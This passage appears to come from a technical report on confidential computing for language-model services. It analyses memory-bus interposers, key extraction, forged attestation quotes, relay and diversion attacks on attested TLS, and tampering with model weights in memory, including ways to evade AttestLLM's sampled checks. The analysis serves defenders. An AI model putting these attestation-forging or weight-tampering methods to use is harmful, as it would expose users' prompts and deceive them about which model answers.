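Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD acknowledged it (CVE-2025-54510), and the researchers made it public in April 2026. They tested only a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, but Tom's Hardware reports that AMD's advisory also lists firmware updates for those two generations. The researchers proposed that the PSP check the lock, or set it itself, and then rebuild its map of memory. Correcting the routing order might require new processors.

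Fabricked could not test Intel's TDX in the same way because Intel does not publish how its memory routing works. TDX also treats the UEFI as untrusted, and uses signed code modules and microcode to check the UEFI's work. Google's Project Zero security team reviewed TDX and found no weakness of this kind, but complained about the missing documentation. The review is only weak evidence that TDX is safe from such an attack.

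Researchers have since found more flaws in AMD's interconnect. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, moved the addresses of devices inside the processor, which tricked the PSP into writing values the attacker had chosen. In November 2026, some of the researchers behind Fabricked disclosed Mior. According to the group's own summary, XCA's *Mior* (2026), the attack diverts both the PSP's reads and its writes to a device the attacker controls. If the PSP reads a value back to check it, the device can return what the PSP expects.

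Mior also forges valid reports, and AMD's fix for Fabricked does not stop it. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the debug-mode version of the attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on a Zen 5 chip. AMD's SEV firmware for Mior was dated 12 August, but AMD planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public.

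### TEE.fail: taking the signing key

The TEE.fail researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, targeted the keys that sign attestation reports. They placed an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory module, in servers with DDR5 memory, the type used in current machines. They built the equipment from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The interposer only records memory traffic, and everything it records from a CVM is encrypted, so it's not obvious how the recordings could reveal anything.

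It does because the encryption is deterministic. If P is a block of data, a its address and K the secret key, the processor stores

C = E(K, a, P).

Nothing in this formula changes between writes, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes 3, then 5, then 3 again to one address, and the encryption turns these into 71, 20 and 71. A listener who doesn't know the key can still see that the first and last values are equal. Once the listener learns that 71 stands for 3 at that address, they can recognize every later 3 written there.

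A program that only ever stores one of 16 values in a 16-byte block produces only 16 ciphertexts, few enough to list, even though the block could hold 2¹²⁸ different values. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the attack as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for data with few possible values, and names the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. Programs that sign messages can produce such data because they often process a secret number in small pieces. A listener who recovers enough pieces can work out the signing key. An earlier attack by the TEE.fail team, WireTap, exploited deterministic encryption on older DDR4 memory to recover the signing key of Intel's quoting enclave, as eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports.

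The standard remedy is to mix a new number into the encryption at each write. The processor would have to store that number for every block and fetch it at every read, which takes memory and time. AMD's newest processors offer ciphertext hiding, which uses less of both and stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory through software. The researchers could still extract keys with this protection on, because they read the ciphertext from the wires instead of through the processor.

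The stolen keys on the Intel side came from machines that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its best status, so a client that required this status would not have kept out a forger with one of these keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper on AMD's signing keys, reports that TEE.fail recovered the complete provisioning certification key on TDX. An Intel platform uses this key to certify its attestation keys.

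This is worse than forging a measurement on a genuine machine, because even the claim that the hardware is genuine can be false. Someone with the key can sign reports on an ordinary computer that has no TEE. The researchers also used extracted keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work outside any protection. An attacker can do all of this after buying one server and taking as long as needed to extract its key, because the forged reports carry a valid certificate chain from Intel and the customer's verifier cannot detect where they were signed.

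AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel had taken a similar position on WireTap and Battering RAM, both attacks on DDR4 memory. It said its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect against altered or replayed data. It also said it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw.

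### DDRop: memory that returns an old value

Encryption can hide data without showing that the data is current. The memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP does not provide freshness, which means the processor cannot verify that a read returns the value most recently written to that address. If an attacker stops a write from reaching memory, the older ciphertext stays there, and the processor decrypts it without detecting that it is out of date.

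Adding an integrity tag does not solve the problem. Suppose the processor stores a tag with each block,

t = MAC(K, a, C),

where MAC is a keyed checksum that only the processor can compute. This exposes an attacker who invents a ciphertext. But an old ciphertext with its old tag still matches, because the pair was valid when the processor wrote it. To detect the replay, the processor has to include a counter v that rises at each write,

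t = MAC(K, a, C, v),

and remember the current v for every block. One terabyte contains about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, so the counters do not fit on the chip. They have to go into memory too, where an attacker could replay them as well.

The usual solution is an integrity tree, in which each node protects a group of counters below it and only the root stays on the chip. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for lower-overhead memory protection, explains that the processor has to check a path from the data to the root, which takes several extra memory accesses. Intel's SGX used to protect only about 96 megabytes against replay. If each node covers eight below it, a tree over 96 megabytes of 64-byte blocks needs 7 levels, and a tree over one terabyte needs 12. A server that holds a language model needs far more than 96 megabytes protected, so Intel and AMD gave up replay protection in order to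 cover more memory.

Battering RAM exploited the missing guarantee on DDR4 by making two addresses lead to the same memory while the machine was running. DDR5's command format makes that impractical, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses an interposer that makes the memory module discard a chosen write without the processor detecting it. Parts for ten devices cost $159 per device, excluding research and assembly. Someone can install the interposer in minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and startup firmware, as the operator does. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which could reveal the attack, but DDRop runs with the memory at full speed.

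On TDX, the researchers used lost writes to gain access to all of memory. Intel's TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages CVMs, keeps an encrypted table for each CVM showing which physical memory it may use. The module fills each new page of this table with empty entries. If that write is lost, the page keeps older contents that the attacker has prepared, and the attacker's own CVM can then reach any physical address.

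They then forged an attestation by starting their own CVM, overwriting its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program, and requesting a report. The TDX module returned a valid report containing the false measurement. In this demonstration they changed MRTD, the register that *OpenPcc*'s client checks. The runtime registers would presumably be no safer, since the attacker could write to the structure where TDX keeps the CVM's state.

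TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which stores a tag with the data. The default mode, logical integrity, has no such tag (Intel, 2025). Under logical integrity, the researchers could also corrupt another customer's CVM, switch on its debug mode and copy its memory. That attack fails under cryptographic integrity because the attacker's CVM writes with a different key, so the tags no longer match. Forging the measurement works in both modes because the attacker alters a CVM that uses the attacker's own key.

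A company that rents a CVM and runs its own software in it should ask for cryptographic integrity, which protects that CVM from tampering by a neighbour. In a language-model service, the operator starts the CVM, not the customer. A dishonest operator can therefore start a rogue CVM, give it the measurement of the approved server and receive the customer's prompts inside it, and cryptographic integrity doesn't prevent this.

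DDRop also works against SEV-SNP, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect there as more limited. The researchers claim forged attestation only for TDX. Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and said attacks that need physical access are outside their threat models. A simple software patch can't fix the weakness, because it is in how the hardware protects memory.

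### Physical attacks as out of scope

The vendors have a fair case. AMD stated the limit in a table in its technical paper on SEV-SNP, and Intel did so in a 2021 publication on SGX, both before these attacks appeared. Guaranteeing freshness for a terabyte of memory would slow down every customer's workloads, including those of the many customers who trust their cloud provider's staff and worry about hackers. Any threat model also has to exclude some attacks, since an attacker with enough time and equipment can open the chip itself.

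But *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), an Intel post about its work with Google on TDX, describes the goal more broadly, as protecting workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". A technician with a key to the server room is an insider, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list such technicians first among the people who could install their device. They also mention tampering during delivery and governments that compel a data centre to give them access. Readers of Intel's post could easily conclude that TDX protects against a dishonest technician, but it protects only against what the technician does through software.

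How much the exclusion matters depends on who controls the machine. Suppose a small company runs a language-model service on CVMs rented from a large cloud provider. The company has no physical access to the machines and can't replace their startup firmware, so it could not use Fabricked or DDRop without help from inside the cloud provider. Attestation therefore still restrains the company, which is the party its customers are most likely to doubt. If the company owns its servers, it has everything these attacks require.

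OpenPcc's protection against a colluding operator and cloud provider assumed that the two could not get a valid CPU quote for their own public key. DDRop lets them get one with a small circuit board that costs far less than the operator's GPU servers, so cost is no obstacle. The remaining deterrents are the risk that an employee reveals the attack and the damage to the business if someone finds the board. These may be strong for a large cloud provider with many staff and much to lose, but weak for a small firm with a single rack.

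AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the security processor. AMD called the flaw out of scope but still released firmware fixes in December 2025 for processors including the EPYC 7003 and 8004 series. It could do so because the fault was in firmware, whereas fixing TEE.fail and DDRop would require changing the memory encryption itself.

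### What a verifier can require

A verifier has three main defences: a minimum firmware version, a list of revoked keys, and evidence about who has had access to the machine. How much each one helps varies greatly between the attacks.

| Attack | Minimum firmware version | Revoked keys | Evidence of custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Excludes hosts that lack the fix | Little use, as the attacker steals no key | Useful only if the custodian also controls the firmware |
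| TEE.fail | No use, as fully updated machines gave up their keys | Stops a stolen key once someone reports it | Useful if it identifies the individual processor |
| DDRop | No use, as there is no fixed version | Little use, as the attacker steals no key | Useful if it covers the machine's whole history |

A minimum version works against Fabricked because of how AMD makes its signing keys. Each processor contains a secret seed s, and the PSP derives the attestation key from the seed and the version numbers v of the firmware:

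k = KDF(s, v),

where KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys. AMD issues a certificate for each version's key. A host on vulnerable firmware can forge the guest's measurement, but its signature only verifies under the certificate for the old version, and a verifier that requires the repaired version will reject it. AMD also gives a "Platform Info Bit" for each of its December 2025 fixes. This is a flag in the attestation report that a verifier can require in addition to the version.

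The protection fails if the seed leaks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports a software-only attack that extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server processor. Anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every firmware version, including versions the machine has never run, so a verifier can't rely on proof that the machine runs the latest firmware. Updating the firmware afterwards doesn't help, because the seed is fixed in the processor's fuses. The verifier has to reject any processor whose seed has been extracted. If it can't tell which Milan processors are affected, the cautious choice for sensitive prompts is to reject every Milan processor.

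Version rules also protect nobody before a fix exists. AMD learned of Fabricked eight months before the public disclosure, and until then customers had no reason to change their policies. After Mior, a policy written for Fabricked was out of date again. Customers should therefore raise the minimum version with every relevant advisory.

A chip maker can revoke a stolen key by listing its certificate as withdrawn, and verifiers that consult the list then stop accepting it. But the theft is hard to detect, because a listening device leaves no trace in later quotes and a careful thief will not publish the key. A verifier that keeps records might notice one processor's key signing for machines in two places at once, but not if the thief uses the key for only one service. With DDRop, the key never leaves the processor. Revoking it makes sense only after someone has caught the operator, who can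 then install the same board in a spare server.

The customer still needs evidence of custody, because a quote identifies a processor but not where it is or who has opened the case. Someone other than the operator has to supply that evidence, or the customer must take the operator's word. An independent data centre, for example, could keep a signed list of the processors in its locked racks, and the verifier could accept quotes only from those processors. This would block the easiest use of TEE.fail, in which the attacker buys a server, extracts its key at home and signs quotes there. The attacker would instead need physical access to a listed machine to get a usable key.

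The list is only as reliable as the data centre's control of the machines. Someone can fit a DDRop board in minutes, so an annual inspection would miss most opportunities, and a new server could arrive with a board already inside. The custodian would need to check the memory modules on delivery, seal the case and log every later visit. Even these precautions would not help if the custodian colluded with the operator or a court order forbade the custodian to speak. A customer who worries mainly about the government of the country where the server is located may do better to choose a server in another country.

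To guard against Fabricked, a customer can have software check the version number in each quote, and can resume normal use once the host has installed the update. No version number will show that a host is protected against DDRop until Intel and AMD ship processors whose memory encryption provides freshness. Until then, a customer should treat a valid TDX quote from an operator's own server as good evidence that outside hackers and remote administrators haven't tampered with it, but as very little evidence that the operator hasn't. A customer worried mainly about the operator should insist on hardware in someone else's custody or keep the prompt off the service.

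## Attested TLS diversion: genuine evidence from the wrong machine

A quote can be authentic and still describe a different machine from the one that receives the data. Suppose an operator keeps one genuine CVM running the approved software but serves customers from ordinary servers. When a customer's client sends a challenge, the ordinary server forwards it to the CVM and returns the fresh quote. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, but the customer's prompts go to an unprotected server. The operator can do this without stealing a key or opening the hardware.

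Engineers have known about this relay attack since at least 2018, when *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, the paper behind Intel's RA-TLS protocol, warned that a compromised endpoint could claim properties that belong to another system. The usual defence is channel binding, which *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) defines as ensuring that the party at the other end of the connection is the one that underwent attestation.

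### Attested TLS message by message

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts most web traffic. Its opening exchange, the handshake, sets up the encryption keys. The server normally identifies itself with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. Attested TLS adds a quote to the handshake or replaces the certificate with one.

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the version in their own product, Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' data inside a CVM. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

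1. The client sends a ClientHello message with a random nonce and a Diffie–Hellman value gˣ, keeping x secret.
2. The server replies with its own value gʸ. Both sides compute the shared secret gˣʸ and use it to encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server creates a new signing key pair and requests a quote whose user-data field contains SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce). It sends the quote inside a certificate for that key.
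4. The server signs the messages so far with the private key, in a message called CertificateVerify, and ends its part with a Finished message.
5. The client checks the quote, recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. Both sides then derive the application traffic key, which encrypts the client's data.

The quote covers the nonce and the signing key, but not the shared secret. A toy Diffie–Hellman exchange, with g = 5 and remainders after division by 23, shows why that matters. The client picks x = 6 and sends 8. The genuine server picks y = 15 and sends 19. An attacker between them picks 3 and sends 10 to each. The attacker then shares the secret 6 with the client and 5 with the server. A quote over the nonce and signing key would look the same in either connection. If the quote also covered a hash of the shared secret, the client would find the hash of 5 where it expected the hash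 of 6, and would close the connection.

### Seven bindings and a formal model

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led the testing of these designs. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) modelled them in ProVerif, a tool that treats cryptographic operations as ideal and searches for message sequences that would let an attacker break a stated property. The property here was that if a client accepts evidence in a session with secret x, and a server produced that evidence in a session with secret y, then x = y.

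They tried four values in the quote's user-data field: the TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and the "early exporter", a value derived from the ClientHello alone. They also tried combining the attestation nonce with the public key, with the exporter, and with both. None of these seven options prevented relaying.

The researchers distinguished three levels of binding. The weakest ties the evidence to the shared secret, the next to the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message, and the strongest to the application traffic key. A quote sent during the handshake probably can't achieve the strongest level, because the application traffic key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, and the quote must be sent before then. They proposed a change to CertificateVerify that achieves the middle level.

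### What the attacker must already hold

"None of the seven" covers attacks that vary widely in difficulty. If the quote covers only a nonce, the attacker needs a position between the client and the server and a genuine machine that will answer challenges, and an operator has both. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp, originally used the TLS nonce this way. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system without finding the attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) point out in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that the review used no formal methods.

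If the quote also covers the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key to sign CertificateVerify. Cocos AI makes a new key for each connection, so the attacker would have to extract it from the CVM while the client was still waiting, which is much harder. Miladinovic and colleagues maintain that their protocol is secure as long as the key never leaves the TEE, but they concede that its security depends entirely on that assumption.

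The key could leak without a general failure of the TEE. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) mentions faulty software, malicious provisioning and poor random numbers as possible causes. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, although the researchers don't claim that this exposed any attested-TLS product. In ordinary TLS, too, a thief with the server's signing key can impersonate the server, so the finding is that these designs add no second barrier against such a thief.

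CVE-2026-33697 concerns the harder attack. The record, reproduced in SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), names only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, and describes an attacker who has extracted the private key. The same research also found vulnerabilities in systems from Meta and in Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* less accurately connects to the CVE itself. The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) lists local access and high complexity among the conditions. In March 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) recorded no known exploitation.

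Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues compare that score with 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores can't support that conclusion. TEE.fail is harmful but has no score, because the chip makers exclude physical attacks. The team's list of critical advisories also mixes different faults. One for Contrast concerns policies that fail to detect some substituted software images. One for Cocos AI concerns a verifier that could accept AMD evidence with an empty user-data field, which left the client no binding to check.

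The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025, and the responses since then have varied:

| System | What its quote covered | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attestation nonce and public key | Acknowledged the attack in February 2026 and planned to adopt the CertificateVerify change |
| Meta's Private Processing | TLS nonce | Updated specification covers an attestation nonce and public key |
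| Contrast | Attestation nonce and public key | Published an advisory on relaying in July 2026 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code | Attestation nonce and public key | Archived in July 2026 |
| Privasys | Evidence not tied to the TLS session | Moved its Go and Rust libraries to attestation after the handshake in September 2026 |

In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's updated design vulnerable. Meta's update is nevertheless an improvement, because an attacker must now obtain a private key as well as relay a nonce.

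### Diversion to a machine anywhere in the world

In a diversion attack, the client connects to a machine it did not mean to reach. The attestation evidence may come from that same machine, whereas a relay attacker presents one machine's evidence while another machine receives the data. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that diversion is possible because RA-TLS and a draft IETF protocol replace the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence. The client learns what software the server runs, but not whose server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

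Redirection does little harm while all those servers are secure, but one compromised machine can endanger every client. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs to control the network and have the attestation key of any one machine in the world. TEE.fail showed that someone can extract such a key at home. OpenPcc's client would also be exposed, because its policy checks the type of processor and GPU but not which individual machine is answering.

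Checking an ordinary certificate alongside the quote stops a stranger from diverting a bank's traffic to a machine in a basement. It does not stop a dishonest operator, who holds the certificate for the service's own domain and can use it on any machine. To guard against the operator, the client needs to get the identifiers of approved processors from somebody else, such as the independent data centre whose signed list would also limit the use of stolen keys. Participants in the IETF discussions have asked how clients would obtain trustworthy identifiers but have not settled the question.

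### Attestation after the handshake and the SEAT group

The most promising repair is to finish the TLS handshake first and attest afterwards. By then the application traffic key exists, so the server can request a quote over a value that both sides derive from the completed session. Miladinovic and colleagues object that some application data would flow before attestation finishes, but a client can send only the challenge at first and hold back the prompt until the quote passes verification. Long connections need repeated checks after the handshake anyway, which weakens the case for building another mechanism into the handshake.

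The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is trying to standardise attested TLS. Its draft on use cases calls for evidence tied to both the connection and a machine identifier, and for attestation to complement endpoint authentication rather than replace it. Two of the group's proposals differ on timing: one sends evidence during the handshake and allows fresh attestation later, while the other, called EXPAT, attests only after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that the first remains open to relaying because its binding contains no shared secret. Sardar is also an author of EXPAT, so he has a stake in the outcome, but the team published its ProVerif models for others to rerun. In March 2026 the team reported no known attacks on post-handshake attestation, which is encouraging but does not prove it secure. Neither proposal is a finished standard, so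 SEAT has not yet closed the gap for products in use.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents another design, TLSLatch, which tries to tie the quote to TLS without modifying existing services. It adds to the evidence a hash of the server's Diffie–Hellman value gʸ, the role "server" and the mathematical group in use. The client recomputes the hash from the ServerHello it received. An attacker who copies gʸ into another connection still cannot derive that connection's keys without y. The scheme depends on software in the guest to confirm that a protected local connection produced gʸ. It also uses only public data, whereas Sardar and colleagues insist on a shared secret, so it needs its own formal analysis before anyone relies on it.

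Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, writes for Anjuna, a confidential computing vendor that sells a competing approach in which the machine attests first, receives a secret, and builds the private connection from it. He correctly says that the research broke a protocol, not the chips. He also claims that Anjuna's approach makes diversion impossible because an impostor with identical software could not attest, but a genuine TEE with that software can, and so can a forger with a stolen key. Whoever hands out the secret must therefore know which machines should have it and tie each delivery to a key inside the right machine.

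### The borrowed GPU report

The same fault can occur inside a server, between the processor and the GPU. TEE.fail tested two applications built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers under TDX. One served Jupyter notebooks (interactive programming documents), and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while the work ran without any TEE protection.

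The trick works because the GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine that uses the GPU. As in the CENSUS test on Google Cloud, the client relies on the CPU quote to identify the guest software that queries the GPU. With a stolen CPU signing key, the researchers could forge that quote and fetch a report from a GPU in another machine. A fresh nonce would not prevent this, since the other GPU can sign it too.

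Newer hardware narrows this gap. The PCI Express device standard now includes TDISP, a protocol that lets a CVM verify a device and lock it to itself. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO build on it. If the server's processor is uncompromised, the client has better grounds to believe that the attested GPU is the attached one. TDISP would not have stopped the TEE.fail attack, because the client learns about the attachment from the CPU side, and someone who can forge the CPU's quote can claim any attachment. SEAT's work does not address this problem either, because it concerns the connection between client and server. A list of CPUs in known locations would help more, and TEE.fail reports that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists.

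### Routers, resellers and AEX

Many customers connect to a reseller, or to a router that chooses among providers, rather than directly to the machine that runs the model. If that intermediary decrypts the traffic, attested TLS between the intermediary and the model server protects that connection but gives the customer no evidence of what happened to the request on the way.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The audit found 17 of them in use across 187 research papers. Their performance differed from the official service by as much as 47.21%, and 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity.

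AEX adds a signature to the response of an existing language-model service. The signer, called the issuer, hashes the request and the output and signs the pair of hashes. The customer recomputes both hashes. Suppose a reseller receives a request for a large model and quietly changes the name to a cheaper one before passing it on. If the original provider is the issuer and the signature covers the whole request, the customer will notice the change because the provider's request hash will not match their own. A customer can also exclude some fields, such as routing labels that a gateway legitimately adds, or cover only named fields. When it covers only named fields, the signature also records which of them were absent, so that a gateway cannot add one undetected.

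Some intermediaries have good reason to alter a request or an answer, for instance to remove personal data. They sign a receipt that links the hash before the change to the hash after it. For answers that arrive in pieces, AEX uses a chain of hashes. If r is the hash of the customer's request, e that of the request as finally executed, and Cᵢ the i-th piece, then, leaving out some fixed labels,

chain₀ = H(r ‖ e),

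chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ Cᵢ)).

Removing, adding or reordering any piece changes the final value. The issuer can also sign intermediate values, so a customer whose connection breaks can still verify the part that arrived.

Guan is explicit about how little this proves. AEX does not show:

- that the service used particular model weights or hardware;
- that there was no hidden prompt, retrieval step or policy system;
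- that the answer is true;
- that an intermediary's permitted change was correct, reasonable or minimal;
- what every intermediate version of the output contained.

The choice of issuer matters more than the cryptography. If the customer accepts the reseller's own signature, the reseller can run any model and sign the result. The original provider is a better issuer when the customer mainly distrusts the reseller, but it is still vouching for its own service. Guan has tested a prototype only on simulated gateways and providers, and presents AEX as a complement to TEE attestation.

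OpenPcc and AEX could be combined if the issuer's signing key existed only inside an attested CVM and the quote covered the matching public key. OpenPcc's answers carry no signature, so a customer cannot show a third party where an answer came from. With AEX, the customer could check that the attested program had signed this answer to this request, even if the answer had passed through a reseller. The customer would still depend on that program to load the advertised weights and compute with them correctly.

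## Changes made after attestation: the Eclypsium memory-tampering demonstration

Even if an attested program loads the advertised weights, an attacker may change them in memory afterwards. A measurement describes what the machine loaded, and NVIDIA describes its attestation handshake as "typically a one-time startup event". Security engineers call the period after the check a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. Requesting a new quote does not close this gap, because the hardware signs the same hashes again.

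### What a later quote would show

An attacker can change a running model's answers by overwriting some of its weights in memory, or the instructions of the inference engine or a GPU kernel. They can also send a request that exploits a flaw in the engine to make approved code do something its developers never intended. These attacks don't affect later attestation quotes, because nothing hashes the altered memory.

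A quote changes during operation only if measured software hashes something new. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can hash files as the system opens or runs them. An attacker who replaces the weights file on disk and restarts the engine may leave a trace if the measurement policy covers that file.

| What the attacker does | Later quote, no reboot | Quote after a reboot |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites weights in memory | Same | Same, and the altered weights are gone |
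| Overwrites code in memory | Same | Same, and the altered code is gone |
| Exploits a flaw in approved code | Same | Same, and the flaw is still there |
| Replaces a file on disk and has it loaded | Different only if measured software hashes the file | Different only if the boot process or measured software hashes the file |

Rebooting a suspect server erases changes to its memory along with the evidence of them, so an investigator who starts with a reboot may find nothing wrong.

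Confidential computing should prevent the first two changes if the attacker is outside the guest. It doesn't prevent the third, which NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* places outside its protection.

### Altering a model through the server's management hardware

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium announced that it had changed a model's answers by tampering with the memory of the machine running it. NVIDIA partnered with the company on the demonstration, according to Garland (2026) in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, and Eclypsium released a full technical report with the post. Lyngaas (2026) covered the work for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

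According to the CNN story carried by Scripps News, the researchers remotely altered the weights of a model on an NVIDIA computing platform. The model then assigned a far higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

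The attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches either the data-processing unit (DPU), a system on a chip that helps run a data centre, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely. From the DPU, the attacker can read and modify code and data in the server's memory. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, called the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. Direct memory access lets a device write to memory without involving the CPU, so the operating system's usual permission checks do not apply.

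The attack also requires someone to have disabled certain security settings. Server hardware can limit which memory addresses each device may reach, and an NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The spokesperson said the scenarios were hypothetical and not new to the industry. Eclypsium replied that such controls work only as well as they are configured.

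CNN did not report whether confidential-computing mode was on. The conditions it described suggest that the mode was off or that the attack reached memory the mode doesn't protect. In confidential mode, the GPU rejects outside attempts to read its memory, and a device that wrote to a CVM's encrypted memory without the key could at most scramble the weights, not set them to chosen values. The demonstration is therefore a warning about ordinary AI servers, probably including many that pass a check of their boot software, and shouldn't count as a break of confidential computing.

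Both companies have an interest in how customers read the result. Eclypsium sells a platform for verifying AI servers and their components, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. NVIDIA would rather customers blamed the configuration than the product. FitzPatrick and another outside expert, Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, both found the work credible. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an attacker who controls a DPU on a badly configured server can change a model's answers, but it is little evidence of how many servers are configured that badly.

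An outside attacker must first break into the management network, though BMC flaws that the researcher HD Moore disclosed in summer 2026 may make that easier. The operator already controls the DPU, the BMC and the security settings, so these conditions do not protect a customer who distrusts the operator.

### AttestLLM: checking a few layers at a time

One response to the gap is to keep checking while the model runs, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do for the weights in *AttestLLM*. They designed the system for makers of phones and similar Arm-based devices who want to stop resellers from replacing the installed model.

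Before shipping the device, the maker slightly adjusts the weights in every layer to add a watermark. For certain secret inputs, a secret calculation on the layer's output then gives a known pattern of bits, 20 per layer on average. The device's TEE stores these inputs in encrypted form, so it can test any layer without running the earlier ones. The model runs outside the TEE. A timer inside the TEE triggers a check every 100 tokens by default. The TEE then copies in a few randomly chosen layers, compares their bits with the expected pattern, and blocks the model if even one bit is wrong.

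Suppose the model has n layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and the TEE samples k layers in each of r rounds. The probability that every round misses the tampering is

P = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]ʳ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. With one altered layer, the fraction in brackets simplifies to (n − k)/n. For a 32-layer model with 4 layers sampled per round, 10 rounds give

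P = (28/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

An attacker who alters a single layer therefore has about a 26% chance of escaping detection over 1,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues give a lower figure of 0.35%, but it is for an attacker who alters 4 of the 32 layers. Reducing the chance below 1% for a single altered layer would take 35 rounds, or 3,500 tokens. Many answers are much shorter, and a 200-token answer allows only two rounds, which miss the altered layer 77% of the time.

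The equation also assumes that an altered layer always fails when the TEE samples it. This was true in the researchers' tests, where they fine-tuned whole layers. But when they fine-tuned all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 84.84% of the watermark bits were still correct, so an average layer had only about 3 wrong bits out of 20. Changing a few weights might leave all 20 correct.

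An attacker who knows the schedule could alter the weights just after one check and restore them just before the next. Every sampled layer would then pass, however many the TEE sampled. Checking at random times would help only a little against brief tampering. If one altered layer were in place a tenth of the time, each check would have a 1 in 80 chance of catching it, and ten checks would all miss it 88% of the time.

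AttestLLM defends against such swaps with a hypervisor that monitors the memory pages holding the model and blocks execution if anything modifies them. This works only if the attacker controls neither the hypervisor nor the operating system, as Zhang and colleagues assume, but on a rented server the operator controls the hypervisor. Such monitoring would probably also miss writes from a DPU, which don't pass through the CPU's page tables.

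On an Arm test board, the checks added 8–9% to the time per token, while running the whole model inside the TEE added several hundred per cent. The maker has to watermark each quantised version separately. When the researchers watermarked a small Llama model before converting it to 4-bit numbers, but not again afterwards, an eighth of its layers failed the check.

### HammerWatch: a record of memory faults

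Software can also alter memory without writing to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The attacker can use the flipped bits to gain control of the operating system.

A single flipped bit can badly damage a model. In 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit changes a weight of 0.5 to 32,768. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack that flips such bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000.

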